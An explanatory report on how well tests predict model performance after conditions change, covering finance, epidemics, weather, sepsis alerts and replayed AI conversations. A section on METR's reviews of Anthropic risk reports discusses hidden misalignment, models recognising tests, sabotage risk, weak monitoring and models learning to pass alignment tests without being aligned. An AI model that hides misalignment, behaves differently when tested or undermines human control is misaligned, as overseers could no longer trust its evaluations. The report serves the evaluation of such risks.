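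WildChat is a collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024, published with their users' consent. Forecasts for three GPT-5 models were wrong by an average factor of 2.4 when based on these older public chats, compared with 1.75 when based on recent private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that 95% of WildChat forecasts for a slightly larger set of models came within a factor of about 11. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six faults most closely linked to tools and long tasks as for the rest. Outside researchers can therefore use public chats to roughly assess common conversational faults, but they would need newer data to test agents.

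Using the latest private conversations should help, but even these go out of date. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical fault varied more from week to week within one model's release than between successive models. Changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions may have caused some of that variation.

### Harms too rare to appear

If each conversation has the same small chance of producing a harm, the chance that a sample contains no examples is:

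**chance of none = (1 − rate)^(number of conversations)**

| True rate of the harm | None in 100,000 conversations | None in 1 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1 million | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99% | 90% |

A harm that occurs once in a million conversations will probably be absent from a replay of 100,000. If the product handles 100 million conversations a day, it will happen about 100 times a day. When a replay of that size contains no examples of a harm, we can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3 in 100,000.

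The grader also has to detect the harm. The researchers who checked GPT-5.4 for new faults assumed their review would catch any fault that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, even 700,000 real conversations could rule out only new faults more common than about 3 in 100,000.

Developers can improve their odds of finding a rare harm by replaying more of the risky conversations. Suppose a harm occurs in one in a million conversations, and only in the 1% that are about chemistry, so its rate among those is one in 10,000. An ordinary sample of 100,000 conversations would include about 1,000 about chemistry and would probably miss the harm. A sample of 100,000 chemistry conversations should contain about ten cases, and multiplying the measured rate by 1% gives the overall rate. This works only if the developer knows which kinds of conversations are risky, and if people were already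 asking the old model for the kind of help that makes the new one dangerous.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

Catastrophic harms are the hardest to estimate from past use, because there are no past cases to count. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic combines several arguments that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with their developers' intentions. One argument is that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in current ones. The limitations Anthropic lists include the possibility that models' abilities and tendencies change suddenly as they grow, which would weaken the argument from earlier models. Models may also recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make tests of current models less reliable.

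METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than on Anthropic's training or safeguards preventing one. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

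The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change.

METR's other 2026 reviews also accepted Anthropic's conclusions more readily than its evidence. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, March 2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is reassuring only about frequent problems. Four weeks without an incident rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about three incidents every four weeks.

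In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed that the risk was low but found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. In November, METR again judged the risk low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

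An argument that depends on a model's limited abilities gets weaker with each more capable release, so developers will need better evidence about how their models behave. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests.

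## What each validation practice can and cannot assure

The table compares the eight cases by what changed, how soon anyone could know that the system was failing, and what the people responsible did:

| Case | What people tested | Change that broke or threatened it | When outcomes could show a failure | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank value-at-risk | Daily loss estimates | Markets became much more volatile | The next day | US regulators froze the penalty in 2020, then left out three weeks of exceptions |
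| Trading strategies | Rules for choosing shares | Other investors made the same trades | Days in a crash, years otherwise | Some funds probably sold, which deepened the losses |
| COVID-19 forecasts | Weekly cases and deaths | New variants and changes in behaviour | One to four weeks | The Forecast Hub withdrew its longer case forecasts |
| Google Flu Trends | Flu estimates from web searches | A pandemic strain, then probably new search features | About two weeks | Google refitted the model in 2009, then changed little until 2013 |
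| Weather models | Temperature, wind and storms | Weather more extreme than the training data | Days, or months for El Niño | ECMWF kept its physics-based model running beside the AI ones |
| Sepsis alerts | Patients' risk scores | COVID-19 patients, and treatment that alerts prompted | Weeks for excess alerts, a long study for missed cases | Michigan paused the alerts |
| Language models on past events | Forecasts and trades | Events after the training cutoff, which a model can't remember | A day to several years | Researchers turned to live questions |
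| Replayed conversations | A new model's rate of misbehaviour | Differences in software and in what users ask for | Days | OpenAI corrected the replay software |

In most of these cases, the system scored well on average in a period without the condition that later caused trouble. The banks' models looked cautious in calm markets, Google's held-out flu season was an ordinary winter, and a single test year for weather models contains mostly familiar weather. More data from the same periods would have made these scores more precise, but no better at predicting performance under the new conditions. Some scores overstated performance even under the old conditions, because later information leaked into the test or someone picked the best of many attempts.

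The cases differ most in how long people took to notice a failure and act on it. Getting outcomes quickly did not ensure a quick response. Google published flu overestimates for two years even though official figures came out regularly, while Michigan paused its sepsis alerts within weeks, without waiting for outcomes. Some of the systems also affect what they predict, as trades and sepsis alerts do, which can make even the outcomes after release hard to interpret.

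### Why every guarantee needs an assumption

A score from old conditions can't limit the error in new ones unless we assume something about how the two differ. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that makes the assumption explicit. For a rule that sorts cases into two classes, and leaving out a term for sampling error:

**error in use ≤ error in the test + difference in inputs + λ**

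Any two rules of the type the modeller might use will disagree at some rate on the old cases and at some rate on the new ones. The difference in inputs is the largest gap between those two rates that any pair of rules produces. λ is the lowest sum of old error and new error that any single rule of that type achieves.

Suppose the small lender's rules could use only whether an applicant is salaried or self-employed. Salaried borrowers default 5% of the time and self-employed borrowers 25%, so the best rule predicts that everyone will repay, and its error equals the overall default rate. In the test data, 20% of borrowers are self-employed, so the error is 9%. In year 11 the self-employed share rises to 40%, a 20-point difference in inputs, and the self-employed default rate rises to 30%, so the error becomes 15%. The same rule is still the best single rule for both periods, so λ is 9% + 15%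 = 24%. The bound on the year 11 error is therefore 9% + 20% + 24% = 53%, which is correct but far too loose to help the lender.

The lender could measure the 20 points from the applications alone, before any new loan fell due, but it needed year 11's outcomes to measure λ. It also could not leave λ out. Suppose the same kinds of people applied in year 11, but those who used to repay now defaulted and the others repaid. The test error and the difference in inputs could both be zero while the rule was wrong every time. λ would then be 100%, because whatever a rule gets right in one period it gets wrong in the other. Ben-David and colleagues regard a small λ as the relevant case in practice, but that is an assumption about the world.

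A small λ isn't enough either. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a proof that a learned rule can fail when the old and new inputs differ too much. The rule can have a more than even chance of being wrong more than half the time, even when λ is small and the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a related proof for cases missing from the old data. If no self-employed person had ever applied, the lender's records would be equally consistent with all of them repaying and all of them defaulting. Any rule would misjudge at least half of them in one of those two scenarios.

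### Holding out whole regimes

When a test period is too uniform, a developer can hold out an entire regime, such as the 2008 crisis, build the model without it and then test the model on it. Days within a regime resemble one another, so the number of regimes matters much more than the number of days. If a model has probability p of failing in a new regime, its chance of passing in n independent regimes is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n passes:

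**95% upper limit on the chance of failure = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

| Regimes passed without a failure | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

If a bank's model did not fail in any of three past crises, the bank can say with 95% confidence only that the model's chance of failing in the next one is below 63%. If each crisis lasted 250 days, counting the 750 days instead gives an upper limit of 0.4%, but that limit applies to the chance of failure per day, and it is valid only if the days are independent. With ten regimes, the upper limit is 26% if the model never failed and 39% if it failed once.

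*Conformal Coverage of Time Series* (2026) provides a test of coverage within a long record that uses blocks of consecutive days to allow for dependence. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outcomes fall outside a model's range, so the measured coverage is 95%. If the misses were independent, the standard error would be 0.7 percentage points. If they all fell in two of twenty 50-day blocks, with 25 in each, the standard error based on variation between blocks would be 3.4 points. The test accounts for clusters of misses in the record, but not for a regime that the record doesn't contain.

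Developers can hold out kinds of situation as well as periods. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) did this in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, using about 45,000 recorded driving scenes and models that predict where vehicles will go. When they held out scenes at random, the four main models' errors in the final position changed by at most 1.3%. They then held out the 15% of scenes that had the most road users with no bearing on the vehicle's behaviour, and erased those road users from the test scenes. Errors on these scenes were 21% to 27% larger than on familiar scenes.

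The random split missed this weakness, and a held-out group that differed in some other way would have missed it too. The choice of measure also matters. For three of the four models, the rate of predicted collisions fell in the held-out scenes, perhaps because erasing road users left fewer of them to collide with.

The regime bound also makes two assumptions that are hard to meet: that future regimes come from the same pool as past ones, and that nobody used the held-out regimes to build or choose the model. A bank can find more crises by going further back, but older markets resemble today's less. In simulations where the process changed very strongly, Schnaubelt found that testing only on the latest block of data gave the least variable error estimates. The 2008 crisis is also hard to hold out, because everyone who builds a trading model today knows what happened, developers may revise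 a model until it passes a test on the crisis, and a language model's training data already contain it.

### Stress scenarios

Once a team has tested a system on the available past regimes, it can test it on invented scenarios. These can include conditions that have never occurred, but they cover only what someone imagined, and the simulated world has to respond realistically. In the Federal Reserve's severe scenario of February 2020, US unemployment peaked at 10%, but actual unemployment reached 14.7% that April.

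A team can use its old scenarios to estimate how much its current ones leave out. Unforeseen variants made half of the US hub's published COVID-19 scenario rounds out of date. A team with a similar record should assume that passing all of its current scenarios gives little direct evidence about perhaps half of the conditions ahead. This estimate is rough because the next surprises may come at a different rate, but it is better than treating the current scenarios as complete.

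A scenario test also needs a comparison with normal conditions. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) had 16 language models manage stock for six simulated businesses, each in a normal quarter, a quarter with a loss of customers and one with a supply shock. Three repeats gave 864 runs, of which 859 produced valid scores. One measure was the share of customers' product lines that an agent had protected against shortfalls. For each model, the test compared how much this share rose between day 14 and day 88 in normal quarters and in quarters when customers were leaving. Without that comparison, an agent that becomes more cautious during any quarter would appear to have responded to the loss of customers.

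Failing a realistic scenario is good evidence that a system has a weakness, and it gives developers something to fix. Passing is weaker evidence that the system is reliable, especially if developers have already adjusted it to handle the same scenarios. Keeping some scenarios secret from the developers reduces that problem, though the people who write them can overlook the same things as everyone else.

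### Ranges that adapt to recent misses

Some methods adjust to a change after it has begun, without predicting it. Conformal prediction builds a range around a forecast from the model's past errors. For a 90% range, it finds the size that 90% of those errors stayed below and extends the range that far above and below the forecast. The range will contain about 90% of outcomes if new errors resemble the old ones.

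Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed changing the percentage after every outcome:

**next aim = current aim + γ × (target miss rate − miss)**

The aim is the miss rate used to set the range, so a lower aim gives a wider range. An outcome outside the range is a miss and counts as 1, while an outcome inside it is a hit and counts as 0. With a target miss rate of 10% and γ set to 0.005, each miss lowers the aim by 0.45 percentage points and each hit raises it by 0.05.

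Gibbs and Candès proved that the average miss rate approaches the target however conditions change. If the aim starts at a:

**distance of average miss rate from target ≤ (the larger of a and 1 − a, plus γ) ÷ (γ × number of steps)**

For 1,000 steps starting at 10%, this bound is (0.9 + 0.005) ÷ (0.005 × 1,000) = 0.181, so the guarantee is only that the average miss rate won't exceed 28.1%. Guaranteeing an average within one percentage point of the target would take 18,100 steps, or about 72 years of trading days.

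The proof needs no assumption about the shift because the method can give an infinitely wide range. Once the aim falls below zero, the range includes every possible outcome and can't miss. The guarantee covers only how often the ranges miss, not how useful they are, so it doesn't conflict with the bound from Ben-David and colleagues. A hospital can't plan its beds around an infinite range. If it caps the width, the guarantee no longer holds, because every outcome could fall outside the widest range allowed.

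A correct average can also hide a month of constant misses. Suppose conditions change so much that every outcome falls outside the range. The miss rate the method aims for starts at 10% and drops by 0.45 percentage points a day, so the method misses 23 days in a row before the aim falls below zero. If the next 207 outcomes all fall inside the range, the aim returns to 10%. The method has then missed on exactly 10% of the 230 days, but all the misses came in the first 23, which is more than a month of trading.

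Results on real data have been much better than this worst case. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 shares. For the government-backed mortgage company Fannie Mae, ranges with a fixed percentage failed in the 2008 crisis, while the adaptive ranges stayed close to 90% coverage. However, Gibbs and Candès measured coverage over two-year windows, so a month without any coverage would lower the figure by only about four points. The method also did much worse when they stopped scaling the errors by the predicted volatility, so it still depends on a sensible underlying model. *SPLICE* (2026), which uses adaptive ranges to fill gaps in time series, also reports coverage much closer to the target than the worst case.

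Requiring average coverage to be very close to its target can make coverage on individual days worse. Even a perfect 90% range will miss about 100 times in 1,000 days, give or take nine or ten by chance. To keep the count closer to 100 than chance would, a method must sometimes give ranges that are too wide or too narrow. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) proved in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that this harm stays negligible until the permitted gap between the average and the target shrinks faster than one divided by the square root of the number of forecasts, the rate at which chance variation shrinks.

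A stricter requirement makes coverage swing from one forecast to the next, even when conditions are stable. With fixed steps of 0.005, the method of Gibbs and Candès is stricter in the long run because excess misses can never exceed 181. Gui and colleagues propose using ordinary conformal ranges and overriding them only when the miss count is about to leave the permitted band.

All these adjustments need outcomes, which may come late. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, El Halabi and Brandt (2026) show that a delay of five steps splits the method into five separate sequences, each of which updates once every five steps, or 200 times in 1,000 steps. With so few updates, the original bound guarantees nothing, because it allows the average miss rate to be 90.5 percentage points from the target.

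El Halabi and Brandt judge a delay in learning outcomes by dividing it by the time over which past errors remain informative. A ten-day delay does little harm if errors stay similar for 100 days, but a lot if they stay similar for only five. In their simulations, this ratio predicted performance well when errors faded gradually back to normal, but less well when volatility varied or the process switched between states. With an abrupt, one-off change, there is no stable period to divide by. A lender that learns about defaults a year later would therefore get little protection from adaptive ranges in a sudden recession.

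### Prospective tests and shadow running

Recording forecasts before the outcomes exist prevents hindsight. Shadow running, which medical researchers call a silent trial, also exposes the system to the faults of live data. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for silent trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

Silent trials are good at finding faults that tests on old records miss. *DEPLOYR* (2023), a system for running models inside hospital records, gives two examples: a broken or mistaken link between the model and its live data, and a test group that the hospital could not have identified at the time. For instance, a researcher using old records may leave out patients who later moved to another hospital, but a live model has to score them before anyone knows they will move. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021) compares how well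 a model of infection risk in hospital patients performs on old records and in live use, and examines how much of the gap comes from differences between the research and live data systems.

A prospective test covers only the conditions that occur while it runs. A year of shadow running may cover a single regime, and even if the system succeeds in it, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of failure in the next regime is still 95%. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub tested its forecasts prospectively from the start, and its case forecasts still failed in successive surges. Prospective testing is much better at showing that a system works now, as it did with Google's AI-written disease forecasts.

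Shadow running can't show how people will respond to a system, because nobody sees its output. *DEPLOYR* lets a hospital choose at random which predictions staff see, so the hospital can measure the effect on patients. Hospitals also need to keep checking the system after release. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) uses the Epic sepsis model to argue for tracking results over time and separately for each ward, site and group of patients. An overall score could stay level while one ward's results got worse and another's improved.

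### Staged release, limits and a fallback

An operator that can't rule out failure can still limit the harm from a failure by releasing the system in stages, starting with a small share of cases and adding more as evidence accumulates. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of AI agents that manage computer systems, ranks test settings by realism, from stored records to a limited live release, known as a canary release. It warns that stored incident records contain many near-duplicates, because the same alerts recur, so an agent may be scored on problems almost identical to ones in its training data.

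The loss before the operator stops a failing system is roughly:

**loss = extra failures per case × cost of a failure × cases per day × days until the system stops**

Suppose an AI agent decides 10,000 refund requests a day, and a change in conditions makes it wrongly pay an extra 5% of them, at $40 each. Correct outcomes may take 37 days to arrive, as they did for a music-streaming service in an example by Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. An alarm that doesn't wait for outcomes might stop the agent after three days:

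| Share of requests the agent handles | Stopped after 3 days | Stopped after 37 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3,000 | $37,000 |
| 100% | $60,000 | $740,000 |

A small first stage helps less if staff act only after seeing a certain number of failures. If they react after finding 20 wrong refunds, those refunds cost $800 whether the agent handles 5% of requests or all of them. The smaller stage saves money only by reducing the failures that accumulate while staff wait for outcomes. It can also be too small to reveal a rare fault. At 500 requests a day, a fault that affects one request in 10,000 would take about 400 days to appear 20 times.

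A spending cap gives a firmer guarantee than a backtest. If separate software stops the agent from paying more than $5,000 a day, refunds over 37 days can't cost more than $185,000, whatever goes wrong with the agent's judgement. This limit holds however conditions change, as long as the cap works, but it restricts useful refunds as well as mistaken ones.

Staged deployment works best when harm accumulates gradually and the operator can reverse or absorb it. It offers little protection if one action can cause a disaster. A small stage can also miss problems that appear only at scale, as in August 2007, when many funds with similar positions lost money together. If conditions change after the last stage, staged deployment helps only if the operator can quickly reduce the system's share of cases again.

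The operator also needs a fallback, such as staff or an older model, that can take over immediately. Without one, a hospital that depends on sepsis alerts can't easily switch them off. The fallback should not fail under the same conditions as the main system, so a second AI weather model is a poor fallback for the first.

Mukundan and colleagues would make permission to use a system depend on evidence that supports its use, including evidence about the period of use. If the evidence falls short, the institution would have to narrow the permitted use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim it relied on or reconsider past decisions. For the refund agent, this could mean a lower cap whenever customers' requests start to differ from those in its tests.

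### Alarms and tests during a shift

A drift alarm flags changes in a model's inputs or outputs, so the operator can investigate before outcomes are known. SR 26-2, the US guidance on banks' models, also recommends monitoring. For applications built on language models, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests running the same automatic checks before and after release, such as whether answers cite their sources and have the right format. A change in the pass rate is a quick warning, though an answer can pass both checks and still be wrong.

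*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) uses drift signals, measured performance over successive periods, and the cost of each intervention to decide when to intervene. The cost matters because alarms are often false or unimportant. According to Leest and colleagues, the usual measures of drift correlate only weakly with losses in performance. A small change in an input the model depends on can reduce performance more than a large change in inputs that hardly matter.

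They propose instead to reproduce the change on older data whose outcomes are known. Suppose a broken link between two databases has erased the listening records of some of the streaming service's customers. The engineers erase the listening records of a similar share of past customers, run the model on them and compare its predictions with what those customers did. If the mix of customers has also changed, they reweight the past customers to match the current mix.

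The result depends on identifying the right cause. Leest and colleagues estimated a model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cancellations it finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. The table shows the average error in the estimates:

| What really changed | Assuming no change in performance | Assuming customers changed | Assuming data broke |
|---|---|---|---|
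| Customers were less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half of activity records became zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was right, but did worse than assuming no change when its assumption was wrong. Combining the methods to allow for both causes usually gave better estimates. For the streaming model with missing data, accuracy estimates that assumed no change were off by an average of 13.5 percentage points. Reweighting alone reduced this error to 4.9 points, and the combined method reduced it to 3.0. These tests were favourable because the researchers created the data faults themselves and gave the method information about which ones had occurred.

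A 12-week example shows what the combined method can and can't find. In week 6, a failed database link affected many customers, but repairing it would have helped the model much less than correcting a changed payment code. In week 8, the model's performance fell sharply as the share of customers leaving nearly doubled, and the method missed it. One possible cause is a change in how similar customers behave, which reweighting old customers can't reproduce. The example also used a lenient alarm threshold, the 10% significance level. Checking five parts of the system weekly for 12 weeks at that level would produce up to about six false alarms even if nothing had changed.

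### How quickly accuracy decays

Even without a sudden break, a model's performance may decline as its training data age. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained image models to tell male from female students in US high-school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. They trained each model on photos up to a given year and tested it on later ones:

| Model | Accuracy for the training period | Average accuracy in later years | Loss |
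|---|---|---|---|
| Medium convolutional network | 93% | 79% | 13.9 points |
| Small, simple network | 69% | 62% | 7.1 points |

The convolutional network, which looks for local details such as the area around the eyes, was much more accurate, but it lost almost twice as much accuracy over time. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the model with the best initial score is often the least robust, and that developers should consider how long a model will run before retraining. This is good advice for long gaps, because the simple network became more accurate than the convolutional one in the most distant years. But on average the convolutional network was still 17 points better in later years, so a developer who chose the simple network because it decayed less would usually have had worse predictions.

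How quickly performance declines also depends on the task. When Holzinger and Colletti used models to sort scientific papers by subject, most lost only about three points, probably because the language model that supplied their inputs had already been trained on the vocabulary of later papers.

*Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) argues that a drop in accuracy often reflects a delay in adapting to new data, and that later data can also be harder to classify. A model that recovers after two months of retraining needs a different remedy from one that never recovers. A rolling-origin test can help tell the two models apart if it uses the retraining schedule planned for live use. It can also show how much accuracy the model lost between past updates, which helps the operator decide how often to retrain.

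### Imperfect tests can still rank models

Despite these limits, a backtest can still help a developer choose between models, which may often be all the developer needs. The model with the lower test error will remain better if the gap between the two models' errors is larger than the difference in how much the new conditions hurt them. Suppose model A has a 5% error in the test and model B has 9%. If the new conditions add three percentage points to A's error and nothing to B's, A remains better. If B's test error were 6%, the same change would make B the better model.

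The driving tests support this argument. Errors in final position rose by more than 20% in the unusual scenes, but the models ranked in the same order as in the random split. The ranking also stayed the same on three of the other four measures. On the remaining measure, the share of predictions that missed badly, the third-place model moved to first.

*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) compares scores from stored conversations with the results of live, randomised experiments on how much people use a chatbot. The developers fixed the method for converting test scores into predictions before the experiments began. Predictions and results agreed most when the two chatbot versions being compared used models from different capability tiers, and agreement was weaker when the tiers matched. An offline test can therefore rule out clearly worse models without a live experiment, but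 it helps less in choosing between two similar ones.

Rankings are least reliable when a change affects models differently. For example, the best COVID-19 model at the start of the Delta wave became the worst a few weeks later.

Backtests are more dependable for rejecting models than for approving them. A model that fails on old data, even with hindsight, probably should not be released unless the test was faulty or conditions have since improved. But the best of the remaining models may still be too unreliable to use. A lender can choose between two models by knowing which is better, but deciding whether to let the better one approve loans requires an estimate of how many bad loans it will approve.
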